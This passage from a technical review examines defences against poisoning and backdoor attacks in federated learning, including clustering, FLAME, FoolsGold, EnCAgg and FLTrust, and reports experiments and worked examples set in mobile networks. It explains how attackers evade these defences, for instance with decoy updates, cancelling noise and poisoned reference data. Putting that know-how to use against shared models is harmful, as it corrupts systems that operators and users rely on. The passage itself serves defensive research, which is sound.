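SecureAFL did about as well as Zeno++ without needing the 100 clean examples that Zeno++ had on its server, and it did much better against backdoors. When attackers enlarged their backdoored updates, the trigger worked on 3% of pictures under SecureAFL, 54% under Zeno++ and 100% without a defence.

The check for abrupt changes can pass poisoned updates and reject honest ones. An attacker that sends the same poisoned update every time has a ratio of zero and always passes, so only the median can stop it. An honest base station whose traffic changes suddenly on a match night may fail. Because the threshold is a percentile, the server would reject roughly one update in five even if every client were honest and behaved steadily. These rejections do little harm in the tests because estimates replace the rejected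 updates.

SecureAFL has the median's limits too. Its proof assumes that fewer than (n − 1)/2 clients are malicious, and its error bound includes a term for the differences between honest clients, as well as terms for poor estimates and long delays.

The simulated delays were also milder than those in a real radio network. The server chose a client at random in each round, so each of the 50 clients reported about once every 50 rounds. A sensor with poor coverage might report once in a thousand rounds, and the server would keep giving full weight in the median to an estimate based on its last report.

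## How far does clustering the updates protect the model?

With clustering, the edge server sorts the updates into groups and decides which groups to use. This protects the model if honest and malicious updates form separate groups and the server can tell which is which. Most designs assume that honest updates resemble one another and outnumber malicious ones, so the server keeps the largest group. FoolsGold, mentioned earlier, assumes nearly the opposite, that honest clients send differing updates and that closely similar updates suggest one attacker controls several clients.

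### Splitting the updates into two groups

The simplest design uses k-means, a standard method that sorts points into a fixed number of groups, here two. The server picks two starting points and assigns each update to the nearer one. It then moves each point to the average of its group and reassigns the updates, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it discards the smaller group and averages the updates in the larger one.

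Suppose ten honest devices train a detector, and for one parameter eight send values of about 1. The other two send values of about 5 because they hold rare data, as the base station beside the stadium does. K-means has to make two groups, so it separates the eight from the two. The server then discards the two updates, although nobody has attacked.

Now three attackers join, and each sends an update of 1.3. This is 0.3 away from the updates of the eight ordinary devices, while the updates from the devices with rare data are 4 away. K-means therefore groups the attackers with the ordinary devices, and the server again discards only honest updates.

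| Clients | Average of the honest updates | Plain average of all updates | Average of the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest devices | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| The same ten and three attackers | 1.8 | 1.68 | 1.08 |

In both cases, the server would have done better without the defence. It could remove a group only when a wide gap separates the two, but in this example the wide gap is between honest devices.

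Attackers can also exploit the fixed number of groups. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others send random models as decoys. The decoys look so unusual that k-means puts them in their own group, leaving the backdoored models grouped with the honest ones. Auror, an earlier defence that splits updates into two groups, also failed against an attack without decoys. The backdoor worked every time on all three datasets in the paper's comparison of defences.

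### FLAME: one dense group, clipping and noise

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME to avoid a fixed number of groups. In each round, the server takes three steps:

1. It compares the directions of all the updates in pairs, using cosine similarity. A density-based method called HDBSCAN then looks for a region where many updates lie close together, and labels the others as outliers. FLAME requires the group to contain more than half the clients, so there can be only one. The server discards the outliers.
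2. It calculates the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and shortens any remaining update that is longer.
3. It averages the updates and adds random noise to every parameter, in proportion to the median length.

Filtering and clipping the updates first reduces the noise needed to remove a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on an intrusion detector for connected devices, with 40 malicious clients among 100. When they used noise alone, removing the backdoor completely took so much that the detector's accuracy fell to 54%. After filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

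FLAME also did well against published attacks. One backdoor attack was tested on word prediction, CIFAR-10 pictures and traffic from connected devices. It worked on 82% to 100% of its targets without a defence and on none with FLAME, while accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its level without an attack. FLAME cut the success rate of the edge-case backdoors described earlier from 43% to 4%, though accuracy fell by five percentage points.

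The clustering step contributes less than these results suggest. In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each used a different amount of poisoned data so that no gap separated the malicious updates from the honest ones. With clustering alone, the backdoor worked every time. The reported rates imply that clustering kept all 80 attackers and removed about 80 of the 120 honest clients. The full method reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero even though it still kept most of the attackers, so clipping and noise must have stopped the backdoor.

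Clustering can misclassify many honest clients as malicious. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested FLAME on five image datasets with no attackers. FLAME classified only 56% to 65% of the clients correctly, so it wrongly labelled the other 35% to 44% as malicious. This is consistent with its design, which accepts any group larger than half.

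FLAME would also remove the two devices with rare data if their updates pointed in a different direction from the others. Even if the filter kept them, clipping would shorten their updates from 5 to the median length of 1. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on non-IID data, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one point even when each client held pictures of a single class. But they measured this in one round near the end of training, so the test doesn't show what a model would lose if the server excluded the same clients from the start.

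FLAME stops working once half the clients are malicious, and an attacker who knows a defence may need far fewer. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested a fully informed attacker on non-IID data with 20 clients. One to four malicious clients defeated individual defences, but three combinations of defences, one built on FLAME, withstood eight. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared eight schemes, including its own combination of clustering and automatic clipping, under five attacks and found that all eight had limited robustness.

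Dou and colleagues' alternative, SafeFL, clusters a single number per client instead of whole updates. The server creates artificial training examples from changes in the shared model, measures each client's error on them, and keeps the largest group of clients with similar errors. With no attackers, this version classified 98% to 100% of clients correctly. However, SafeFL creates its examples from the first 25 or 30 rounds of training. During those rounds, it protects the model by running k-means and keeping the largest group, so an attacker who got through that filter could influence the examples.

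### FoolsGold: distrusting clients that look alike

A Sybil attacker with enough fake clients can form the largest group, so FoolsGold looks for suspiciously similar updates. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) begins by showing how few fake clients an attacker may need. Ten honest clients each held images of one handwritten digit, and the attacker's clients held 1s labelled as 7s. One attacking client made the model misread 36% of the 1s as 7s, and two made it misread 96%, because they outweighed the only honest client that had any 1s.

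FoolsGold gives each client a weight as follows:

1. The server adds up all the updates a client has sent so far, which averages out some of the randomness of single rounds.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between these totals for every pair of clients.
3. It reduces the similarity score of a client whose match has an even closer match elsewhere. Such a client may be an honest one that holds the data under attack.
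4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, then rescales the results so that the largest is 1. Call the result a.
5. It sets the client's weight to ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5, raising anything below 0 to 0 and lowering anything above 1 to 1.

Suppose three fake clients have similarities of 0.95 with one another, while most honest clients have no similarity above 0.2. Step 4 gives these honest clients 0.8, which becomes 1 after rescaling, and the fake ones 0.05, which becomes about 0.06. The final weights are 1 for the honest clients and 0 for the fake ones. Without step 3, an honest client with a similarity of 0.8 to the fake ones would also get 0. Step 3 reduces that similarity to 0.8 × 0.8/0.95 = 0.67, which gives the client a weight of 0.13, so it still loses most of its influence.

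The method doesn't need an honest majority or an estimate of how many clients are malicious. In one test, it protected ten honest clients from 990 fake ones. When Fung and colleagues varied how much data the clients had in common, five attackers never succeeded on more than 1% of their targets.

A single attacker is harder for FoolsGold to stop because it has no accomplice sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum for this case, although they found that Multi-Krum performs poorly on non-IID data. In a network intrusion test with one attacker, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. Like Krum, FoolsGold is hard to scale because it compares every pair of clients, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the server also needs memory for the stored models.

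Nguyen and colleagues found that FoolsGold stopped a backdoor in a word prediction task whose clients were Reddit users with very different writing styles. The same attack succeeded every time against FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 and on traffic from connected devices. FoolsGold therefore seems to suit strongly non-IID data, where a defence that keeps the largest group is most likely to remove honest clients.

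### Noise that makes attackers look different

Fung and colleagues foresaw that two attackers could hide the similarity between their poisoned updates by adding random noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. The noise cancels out when the server adds the updates, and the poison remains. If the poisoned part of each update has length 1 and the noise has length 3, at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the two updates falls from 1 to (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) = −0.8.

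In *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*, Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues tested a version of this attack with mobile networks in mind. They used 40 clients with IID images of handwritten digits, and between 4 and 20 of the clients labelled 1s as 7s. The attackers replaced 10% of the values in their updates with noise that largely cancelled out within groups of four. The replaced values were ones that matter little to the model, such as those for the black edges of the images.

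The result depended on the noise scale, which sets the size of the noise relative to the average value in the update. With 12 attackers, the attack failed at a noise scale of 10, succeeded in 65% of runs at 80 and in every run from 95 upwards. After a successful attack, the model recognised no 1s. The noise made the attackers' updates less alike than those of the honest clients, who held similar data, so FoolsGold reduced the honest clients' weights rather than the attackers'.

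Fung and colleagues counter the noise by comparing only the parameters that most influence the model's answers. On handwritten digits, this worked when the server used fewer than 10% of the parameters, but at 1%, accuracy began to suffer because honest clients also looked alike. Siriwardhana and colleagues object that attackers can add noise to important parameters too, though this weakens the attack.

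They propose a repair based on clustering. The server calculates the average size of the values in each update and splits the clients into two groups by this number. It then divides the higher group's average by the lower group's. If the ratio is high enough compared with a chosen threshold, the server discards the higher group as noisy. Otherwise it uses FoolsGold. The table shows how often this stopped 12 attackers, with 20 runs for each figure:

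| Noise scale | Threshold 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 85% | 20% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 55% | 20% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 120 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 85% | 10% | 0% |

At a noise scale of 100, the repair succeeded in every run with a threshold of 1.6 or below, but in only one of 20 runs with a threshold of 2.0. When the threshold is too high, the server falls back on FoolsGold, which fails under this much noise.

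Siriwardhana and colleagues acknowledge that a very low threshold may penalise honest users, and they suggest adjusting the threshold in every round. A low threshold did no visible harm in the tests without attackers, where the model still recognised 94% to 95% of the 1s. But those clients held IID data, so the server could discard some honest clients without losing any kind of image. In the ten-device example, the two groups have a ratio of 5, far above every threshold in the table, so the repair would discard the two devices with rare data at any of these settings.

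### EnCAgg: clustering around clients known to be honest

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, try to keep unusual honest updates and to withstand a malicious majority. They write that their method does not rely on "access to trusted data". However, the server has to know at least two clients that are certainly honest, and it uses their updates as a reference. That is also a source of trust. The method works like this:

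1. The server reduces each update to two numbers, using the two directions in which the updates vary most. This gives a flat map with one point per client.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients on the map and picks one of the shorter distances as its radius.
3. It groups points that have enough neighbours within that radius and labels isolated points as noise. It keeps the group that contains the known honest clients, or the nearest group if they are isolated themselves. It discards any member more than three radii from every known honest client, and sets the noise points aside for a second look.
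4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The server repeats the grouping with these points included, so they can act as bridges to honest clients that were just out of reach.
5. The server discards the artificial points and everything outside the honest group, then averages the original updates of the remaining clients.

The tests used 20 clients for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, and 50 for MIND, a news recommendation dataset. Malicious clients decided in each round whether to attack. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 82.0% with plain averaging and no attack, and 81.6% with EnCAgg. Under attack it was:

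| Attack and share of malicious clients | No defence | DPFLA, which uses k-means | FLTrust, which uses trusted data | EnCAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-FedRec, 10% | 40% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| *A Little Is Enough*, 10% | 37% | 40% | 56% | 81% |
| Min-Max, 10% | 43% | 41% | 53% | 81% |
| UA-FedRec, 60% | 6% | 3% | 79% | 82% |
| *A Little Is Enough*, 60% | 17% | 17% | 20% | 81% |
| Min-Max, 60% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 80% |

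K-means stopped UA-FedRec, an attack first designed for news recommendation, when few clients were malicious, but it made almost no difference against the two attacks whose updates stay close to honest ones. EnCAgg withstood all three attacks, even when most clients were malicious. On MIND, where guessing scores 50 on the main ranking measure, EnCAgg scored 65.2 without an attack and at least 62.9 when 60% of clients were malicious.

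Like BR-DRAG, EnCAgg can get past the honest-majority limit because it has trusted information, which most of the rival defences lacked. But trusted information alone doesn't explain the difference, since FLTrust also had a trusted source and still failed against two of the attacks.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and hid their changes in directions that the flat map leaves out. When 60% of clients were malicious, accuracy was 94.7% with EnCAgg and 73.1% without a defence.

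The evidence that EnCAgg preserves rare data is weaker. The paper doesn't report how unevenly the images were distributed among the clients, and in a test on MIND, removing the artificial points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points.

The bridges may also let attackers into the honest group. Suppose that in the ten-device example the server knows that two of the eight ordinary devices are honest. They send 0.95 and 1.1, which sets the radius at 0.15. The three attackers at 1.3 are just outside the radius, but an artificial point at 1.2 could connect them to the honest group. The two devices at 5 are much more than three radii from both known clients, so the server discards them whatever the network generates.

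An operator would therefore need known honest clients that hold the rare kinds of data as well as the common ones. It could perhaps vouch for some of its own base stations, but hardly for customers' phones. If an attacker compromised one of the known clients through its supplier, that client could influence which group the server trusts.

### A separate model for each cluster

Clustered federated learning keeps the smaller groups and trains a separate model for each group. In a well-known version, the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), the server sends every client several models. Each client trains the one with the lowest error on its own data. The server then averages the updates for each model separately. In the ten-device example, the eight ordinary devices would move their model by 1, and the two with rare data would move theirs by 5.

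Clustering solves the problem of rare data as long as every client is honest, although the smaller group has less data to learn from. The smaller group is also easier to attack. The three attackers make up 23% of all 13 clients and 27% of the larger group if they join it. If they join the two devices with rare data instead, they make up 60% of that group, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can protect it. Under IFCA, the attackers choose which group to join.

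Attackers who end up in a cluster of their own do little harm, because they spoil a model that no honest client uses. But attackers who imitate honest clients well enough can join their cluster instead. Honest clients can also join the attackers' cluster, because a backdoored model performs well on their ordinary data.

In experiments, the protection depends heavily on how well the method separates the clients. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025) tested whether clustering could protect honest clients from clients whose data contained a backdoor. With perfect clusters, accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures containing the trigger was 97.6%. The paper's own method matched this, but IFCA reached only 77.7% and an older method 39.9%. Several methods failed to separate the clients at the start of training, which was enough to leave the models somewhat sensitive to the trigger.

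Grouping similar clients can also put an attacker together with the clients it can harm most. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) measured this on handwritten characters, with 1% of the clients compromised. The backdoor worked 98% of the time on the honest clients whose data most resembled the attackers', and 32% of the time on the least similar half.

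Li, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *EBS-CFL*, compared IFCA with FedAvg when 40% of the clients were malicious. They used flipped labels and Sine, an attack designed to get past checks on cosine similarity. The model's final accuracy was:

| Attack | How uneven the data was | FedAvg | IFCA | EBS-CFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Very | 39% | 48% | 62% |
| Flipped labels | Moderately | 45% | 38% | 65% |
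| Flipped labels | Slightly | 42% | 50% | 66% |
| Sine | Very | 13% | 12% | 61% |
| Sine | Moderately | 14% | 10% | 65% |
| Sine | Slightly | 44% | 42% | 67% |

IFCA did better than FedAvg in two of the six cases and worse in the other four, so separate models alone gave no reliable protection. Each cluster needs its own defence. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (2019) proposed an early method of clustering devices that was meant to withstand Byzantine clients.

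EBS-CFL's much better results come from checking each update against an update that the server calculates for the same cluster from a small, clean dataset. The server therefore needs clean examples for every cluster, including those with rare data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how uneven data affects federated learning, recommends filtering more cautiously when data is non-IID and warns that strongly non-IID data may require a trusted signal, such as validation data on the server.

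## How far does a trusted reference dataset protect the model?

An edge server with its own small, clean dataset, called a reference or root dataset, can judge each client's update against that data instead of against other clients' updates. The server can discard updates that make the model perform worse on the dataset, or it can train on the dataset itself and give more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. Both methods can work even when most clients are malicious, but they protect the model only on the kinds of data that the reference dataset covers.

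### Rejecting updates that raise the error

Fang and colleagues, whose attacks defeated Krum and the trimmed mean, also proposed a defence. For each client, the server builds the model with and without that client's update and tests both versions on the reference dataset. It then discards the updates that increase the error most, removing as many as it expects to be malicious.

Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta presented in 2019, tests each update separately:

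score of xᵢ = L(w) − L(w + xᵢ) − ρ·‖xᵢ‖²

Here w is the current model, xᵢ is the update from client i, L is the loss on a few reference examples, and ρ sets the penalty for long updates. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. The operator must set b to at least the number of malicious clients.

Suppose the current loss is 0.50 and the penalty is 0.01 for every update. The reference data comes from ordinary base stations and contains no examples of sudden crowds.

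| Update | Loss afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, from an ordinary station | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Honest, from the station beside the stadium | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Sign-flipped | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Backdoored | 0.46 | 0.03 |

With b set to 2, the server removes the sign-flipped update and the stadium's update but keeps the backdoored one. No reference example contains the trigger, so the backdoored update looks as useful as an honest one.

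Fang and colleagues' version is also slow, because the server has to run its aggregation rule once more for every client. It often failed in their own tests, according to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020).

### FLTrust: weighting updates by direction

In FLTrust, the server trains on its reference dataset just as a client trains on local data. Each round then works like this:

1. The server trains the current model on the reference data and obtains its own update, x₀.
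2. It gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the client's update and x₀. Negative scores become 0:

   tᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity of xᵢ and x₀)

3. It stretches or shrinks each client's update to the length of x₀:

   x̄ᵢ = (‖x₀‖/‖xᵢ‖)·xᵢ

4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust, and changes the model by the result:

   new model = old model + α·(t₁x̄₁ + … + tₙx̄ₙ)/(t₁ + … + tₙ)

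The learning rate α sets the step size. The operator doesn't have to guess how many clients are malicious, and a client can't gain influence by claiming to have more data.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). One honest device and two attackers send these updates:

| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest device | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
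| Attacker A | (−10, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Attacker B | (3, −4) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The server calculates

(0.8·(0.8, 0.6) + 0.6·(0.6, −0.8)) / (0.8 + 0.6) = (1, 0)/1.4 ≈ (0.71, 0)

This is much better than the plain average, (−2.07, −1.13), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. But attacker B has erased the honest device's change to the second parameter, and that change was all the device had added beyond the reference data. The server can't tell which client is right about the second parameter, because its own data gives no reason to move that parameter either way.

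Xiao and colleagues' BR-DRAG uses the reference data differently but doesn't solve this. It turns each update towards the server's direction instead of weighting it. With a correction strength of 0.5 and every update scaled to the server's length, the average in this example is about (0.83, −0.03), so the honest device's change to the second parameter has again disappeared.

FLTrust can also exclude an honest client's update completely. In the earlier example, three base stations sent about 1.0 for one parameter and the stadium sent −2.5. If the reference data contains only ordinary traffic, the server's own update will be close to 1.0, so the stadium will get a trust score of 0.

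### Results of the original tests

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and on motion data from smartphones. There were 30 to 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the server held 100 reference examples. On CIFAR-10, the model's error rate was:

| Attack | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Flipped labels | 21% | 27% | 18% |
| Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean | 81% | 72% | 20% |
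| Attack designed against FLTrust | 90% | 69% | 20% |

In the last attack, the attacker knew every client's update and the server's update. Under untargeted attacks, FLTrust's error on all six datasets was at most four percentage points higher than FedAvg's error without an attack. A backdoor attack succeeded on every targeted CIFAR-10 image under FedAvg, but on 2% of them under FLTrust.

FLTrust also kept working against attacks designed specifically to defeat it when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues write in their summary that fewer than 100 reference examples are enough, but their main tests used exactly 100. On non-IID digit data, they varied the number from 50 to 500 and found only slight improvements beyond 100.

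They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the same digits, the full method had an error of 5% without an attack:

- Training on the reference data alone gave 21%, so the clients' data was still worth having.
- Keeping negative trust scores gave 28% without an attack and at least 90% under every attack.
- Without rescaling, an attacker who enlarged its backdoored updates raised the error to 94%.
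- Adding the server's own update to the average, with a trust score of 1, let the attack designed against FLTrust raise the error to 94%, compared with 6% for the full method.

The tests did not include *A Little Is Enough* or Min-Max, both of which seriously damaged FLTrust in the *EnCAgg* tests described earlier. That damage is plausible because both attacks keep their updates close to honest ones, so FLTrust is likely to give them a positive trust score. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) measured a much smaller loss from the same two attacks, at most about 12 percentage points with 20% malicious clients, and found FLTrust the most consistent of the defences they tested.

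Cao and colleagues proved that FLTrust's final model stays within a certain distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the clients' data and the reference data come from the same distribution. The permitted distance grows roughly with √(d/r), where d is the number of parameters and r is the number of reference examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100, and reducing it to 1 would take a million examples. The proof therefore doesn't explain why 100 examples were enough in the tests.

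### When the reference data is unbalanced

The reference dataset in the main tests was a random sample of the clients' clean data. Cao and colleagues also tried datasets that contained too much of one class. The table gives error rates for CIFAR-10 and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. Both have ten classes, so a balanced dataset has 10% from each, and random guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

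| Share of the reference data from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed against FLTrust | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 11% | 12% | 15% | 16% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack designed against FLTrust | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate class imbalance in its reference data. But when 60% of that data came from one class, the clothing model had an error of only 15% without an attack and did no better than guessing under attack. An operator therefore can't conclude that its reference data is good enough just because the model performs well when no one is attacking it.

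Mouri and colleagues repeated the test on customer purchase records with 100 classes, using an attacker with no knowledge of the defence. As one class's share of the reference data rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 60.2% without an attack and from 65.1% to 43.1% with 20% malicious clients. Accuracy declined more gradually than in Cao and colleagues' tests, but the attacker in this test also knew far less.

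A random sample of network traffic would be unbalanced because most traffic is normal. If one type of attack makes up 1% of the records, a random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing none of it. An operator should therefore deliberately choose examples from every class.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *martFL*, studied this problem in a data market, where a buyer trains a model on the data of many sellers. The buyer acts as the server and has 120 to 200 reference examples, mostly from half of the classes. In one test, 20% of the sellers also had unbalanced data and none were malicious. Li, Liu and colleagues compared FLTrust with their own method and with CFFL, which weights each seller by its model's accuracy on the reference data and by its past contributions. The final accuracy was:

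| Task | FLTrust | CFFL | martFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 67% | 77% | 89% |
| Sorting news articles by topic | 44% | 44% | 80% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 63% | 64% |

On CIFAR-10, FLTrust did no better than guessing, even without an attack. It favoured sellers whose data was unbalanced in the same way as the buyer's. CFFL avoided this collapse, which suggests that checking accuracy may tolerate missing classes better than comparing update directions. However, Li, Liu and colleagues found CFFL more vulnerable than FLTrust to malicious sellers.

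With balanced reference data, FLTrust came within three percentage points of martFL on all four tasks. The sellers' data was also balanced in that test, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reference data alone.

martFL starts from the buyer's data but does not keep using it as the standard of comparison:

1. In the first round, the buyer scores every update by its cosine similarity with its own update, as in FLTrust.
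2. It groups the scores with k-means, discards the lowest group when the scores are widely spread, and combines updates from the better groups.
3. It tests the selected sellers' models on the reference data and picks the best one. That seller's update becomes the standard of comparison in the next round.

The standard can therefore come from a seller with more varied data than the buyer has, but the buyer picks that seller using its own unbalanced data and may pick badly. Li, Liu and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the chosen update had a positive cosine similarity with an update trained on plenty of good data. In the hardest backdoor test, 40% of sellers were malicious and another 30% had the same imbalance as the buyer. The choice was correct in 95% of rounds on CIFAR-10 but only 58% on news articles, where the buyer's data came mostly from two of the four topics.

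### Keeping data from earlier training

An operator that trains a first model centrally and then improves it with federated learning can keep some of the original data as a reference. *Federated Art Chase*, a study prepared for a summer school in October 2026, tested this. The server kept 100 labelled sketches from each of ten classes. Ten clients with non-IID data then trained only the model's last layer for 50 rounds.

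| Attack | Malicious clients | Their weight under FedAvg | Their weight under FLTrust | Attack success under FedAvg | Attack success under FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles relabelled as donuts | 30% | 34% | 19% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Backdoor | 30% | 34% | 18% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| Backdoor | 50% | 50% | 27% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| Backdoor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy when there was no attack, and it made the runs only 6% longer. It greatly weakened the attacks as long as some clients were honest. But it didn't completely stop the backdoor attack when half the clients were malicious. The attack's success rate rose from 3.0% to 4.0% in the last ten rounds.

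FLTrust never excluded any client in these tests. Average trust scores were 0.38 to 0.43 for honest clients and 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones. The malicious clients scored above zero because most of their training data was clean, so their updates were mostly similar to the server's.

The honest scores also show that the server can check only a small part of an update. If an update has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the server's, the part perpendicular to the server's is √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92 times as long as the whole update. Honest clients' changes in those directions partly cancel out, but attackers can coordinate theirs, as attacker B did in the two-parameter example.

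These results are probably close to the best case, because the reference data came from the same distribution as the test data and the attackers didn't adapt to FLTrust. Each experiment also ran only once.

### Can an attacker poison the reference data?

An attacker who controls the reference dataset can make the defence reject honest devices. In the earlier example, if poisoned reference data changes the server's update from (1, 0) to (0, −1), the honest device's similarity becomes −0.6, so its trust score is 0. Attacker A also gets 0 and attacker B gets 0.8, so only attacker B's update changes the model.

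Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the reference data is poisoned, for example by an insider or because it came from the internet. They reply that the dataset is small enough for employees to create and label by hand. That is convincing for 100 pictures of digits, but network traffic is harder to label because recognising an attack in a list of packet statistics takes expertise. Mistakes also matter more in a small dataset, since five false labels among 100 records affect 5% of the data.

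Cao and colleagues varied the size and balance of the reference dataset but did not test a poisoned one. They suggest dividing the data into parts with different levels of trust, so that carefully checked records count for more than doubtful ones, but leave this to future work.

### What happens when the network changes?

Reference data also goes out of date. A new frequency band changes the signal measurements, a new housing estate changes the daily traffic pattern, and a new kind of attack has no examples in last year's dataset.

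An outdated dataset can favour clients that keep the model from adapting to new conditions. Suppose conditions have changed and honest updates now point 60 degrees away from the server's. Honest clients then get a trust score of 0.5. An attacker that keeps sending updates suited to the old conditions can score close to 1, which gives it nearly twice the influence of an honest client.

The operator can replace the data regularly, which takes little work if 100 or 1,000 records are enough, but each replacement gives an insider another chance to poison it, and someone has to label the new records. If a new kind of attack reaches a base station before the operator has added examples of it to the reference data, the station's update may get little weight just when it is most useful.

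The server can also monitor the trust scores. If almost all of them fall together, the reference data may be out of date, but a widespread attack could have the same effect. When every client in *Federated Art Chase* was malicious, the average score fell from about 0.39 to between 0.23 and 0.25.

None of these studies changed the data distribution during training, so they don't show how quickly the protection fades as the network changes. The tests on unbalanced data are the nearest evidence, but a reference dataset can have the right share of every class and still be out of date.

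### Does the server need its users' data?

Mouri and colleagues object that a trusted reference dataset violates the federated learning principle that the server should not store client data. They still recommend FLTrust when an operator can collect such a dataset.

The reference data doesn't have to come from users, though. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, whose employees typed on its Gboard keyboard to create reference data for next-word prediction. But employees may not type like the public. In the main FLTrust tests, the experimenters took the reference data from the clients, so it matched the clients' data. An operator that respects its users' privacy can't do this, so its reference data will probably be less representative than the data used for FLTrust's best results.

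A mobile operator has an advantage over most companies here, because its equipment already measures much of what its models need to learn. Base stations count connection attempts and measure load without reading anyone's messages. For traffic forecasting, later measurements supply the labels without extra labelling work. For an intrusion detector, the operator can attack its own equipment in a test network and record the result. Edge-IIoTset was built in much the same way.

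Measurements from the operator's own equipment are safer than phones' reports, which malware can falsify. However, an attacker with enough phones can still create real but misleading traffic. The operator's data is also of little use to the owner of a keyboard app, who runs a separate federation and needs examples of typing.

Synthetic data could fill some of the gaps. A simulator can simulate a stadium crowd or a flood of connection requests, with correct labels and no personal data. But it can only produce situations that its designers thought of, and any unrealistic detail will pull the server's update in the wrong direction. A generative model trained on a small real sample may miss whatever the sample lacks. SafeFL, described earlier, needs no real sample, but an attacker may influence its artificial examples in the early rounds.

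The experiments with FLTrust and martFL described here took their reference data from the same datasets as the clients' data, so they don't show how well simulated traffic would work as reference data. An operator could test this with little effort, using a few base stations that it has good reason to trust, including some in unusual places. If their updates regularly get trust scores near zero, the reference data is missing some kind of traffic that those stations handle.

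## Does differential privacy also protect against poisoning?

Robust rules, clustering and reference datasets all require the edge server to evaluate the updates. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one client, honest or malicious, can affect the finished model. Researchers developed it to stop published results from revealing personal data, but a tight limit also makes it hard for a single client to poison the model.

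Differential privacy protects against a few attackers, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as their number grows. Noise that clients add themselves can even help an attacker. Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, warn that differential privacy doesn't by itself deal with malicious clients.

### What the guarantee promises

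A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one client's data, and any set E of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The probabilities come from random noise that the method adds during training. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small extra allowance, often well below 1%.

Suppose that training with honest clients has a 1% chance of producing a detector that misses a certain port scan. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, replacing one honest client with a malicious one can raise that chance to at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 1.1%.

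This is client-level privacy. Record-level privacy, where D and D′ differ in only one record, protects the model much less against a hijacked phone, because the attacker can change every record on it. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* that client-level privacy also gives record-level privacy with the same ε. To derive a client-level guarantee from a record-level one, an operator has to count each of the client's records as a separate change, which gives a very loose limit.

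### Who adds the noise?

In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise. It shortens each of the m updates it receives to at most a length S, adds them up, adds random noise with standard deviation σ·S to every parameter, and divides by m:

new model = old model + (1/m)·(clip(Δ₁) + … + clip(Δₘ) + noise)

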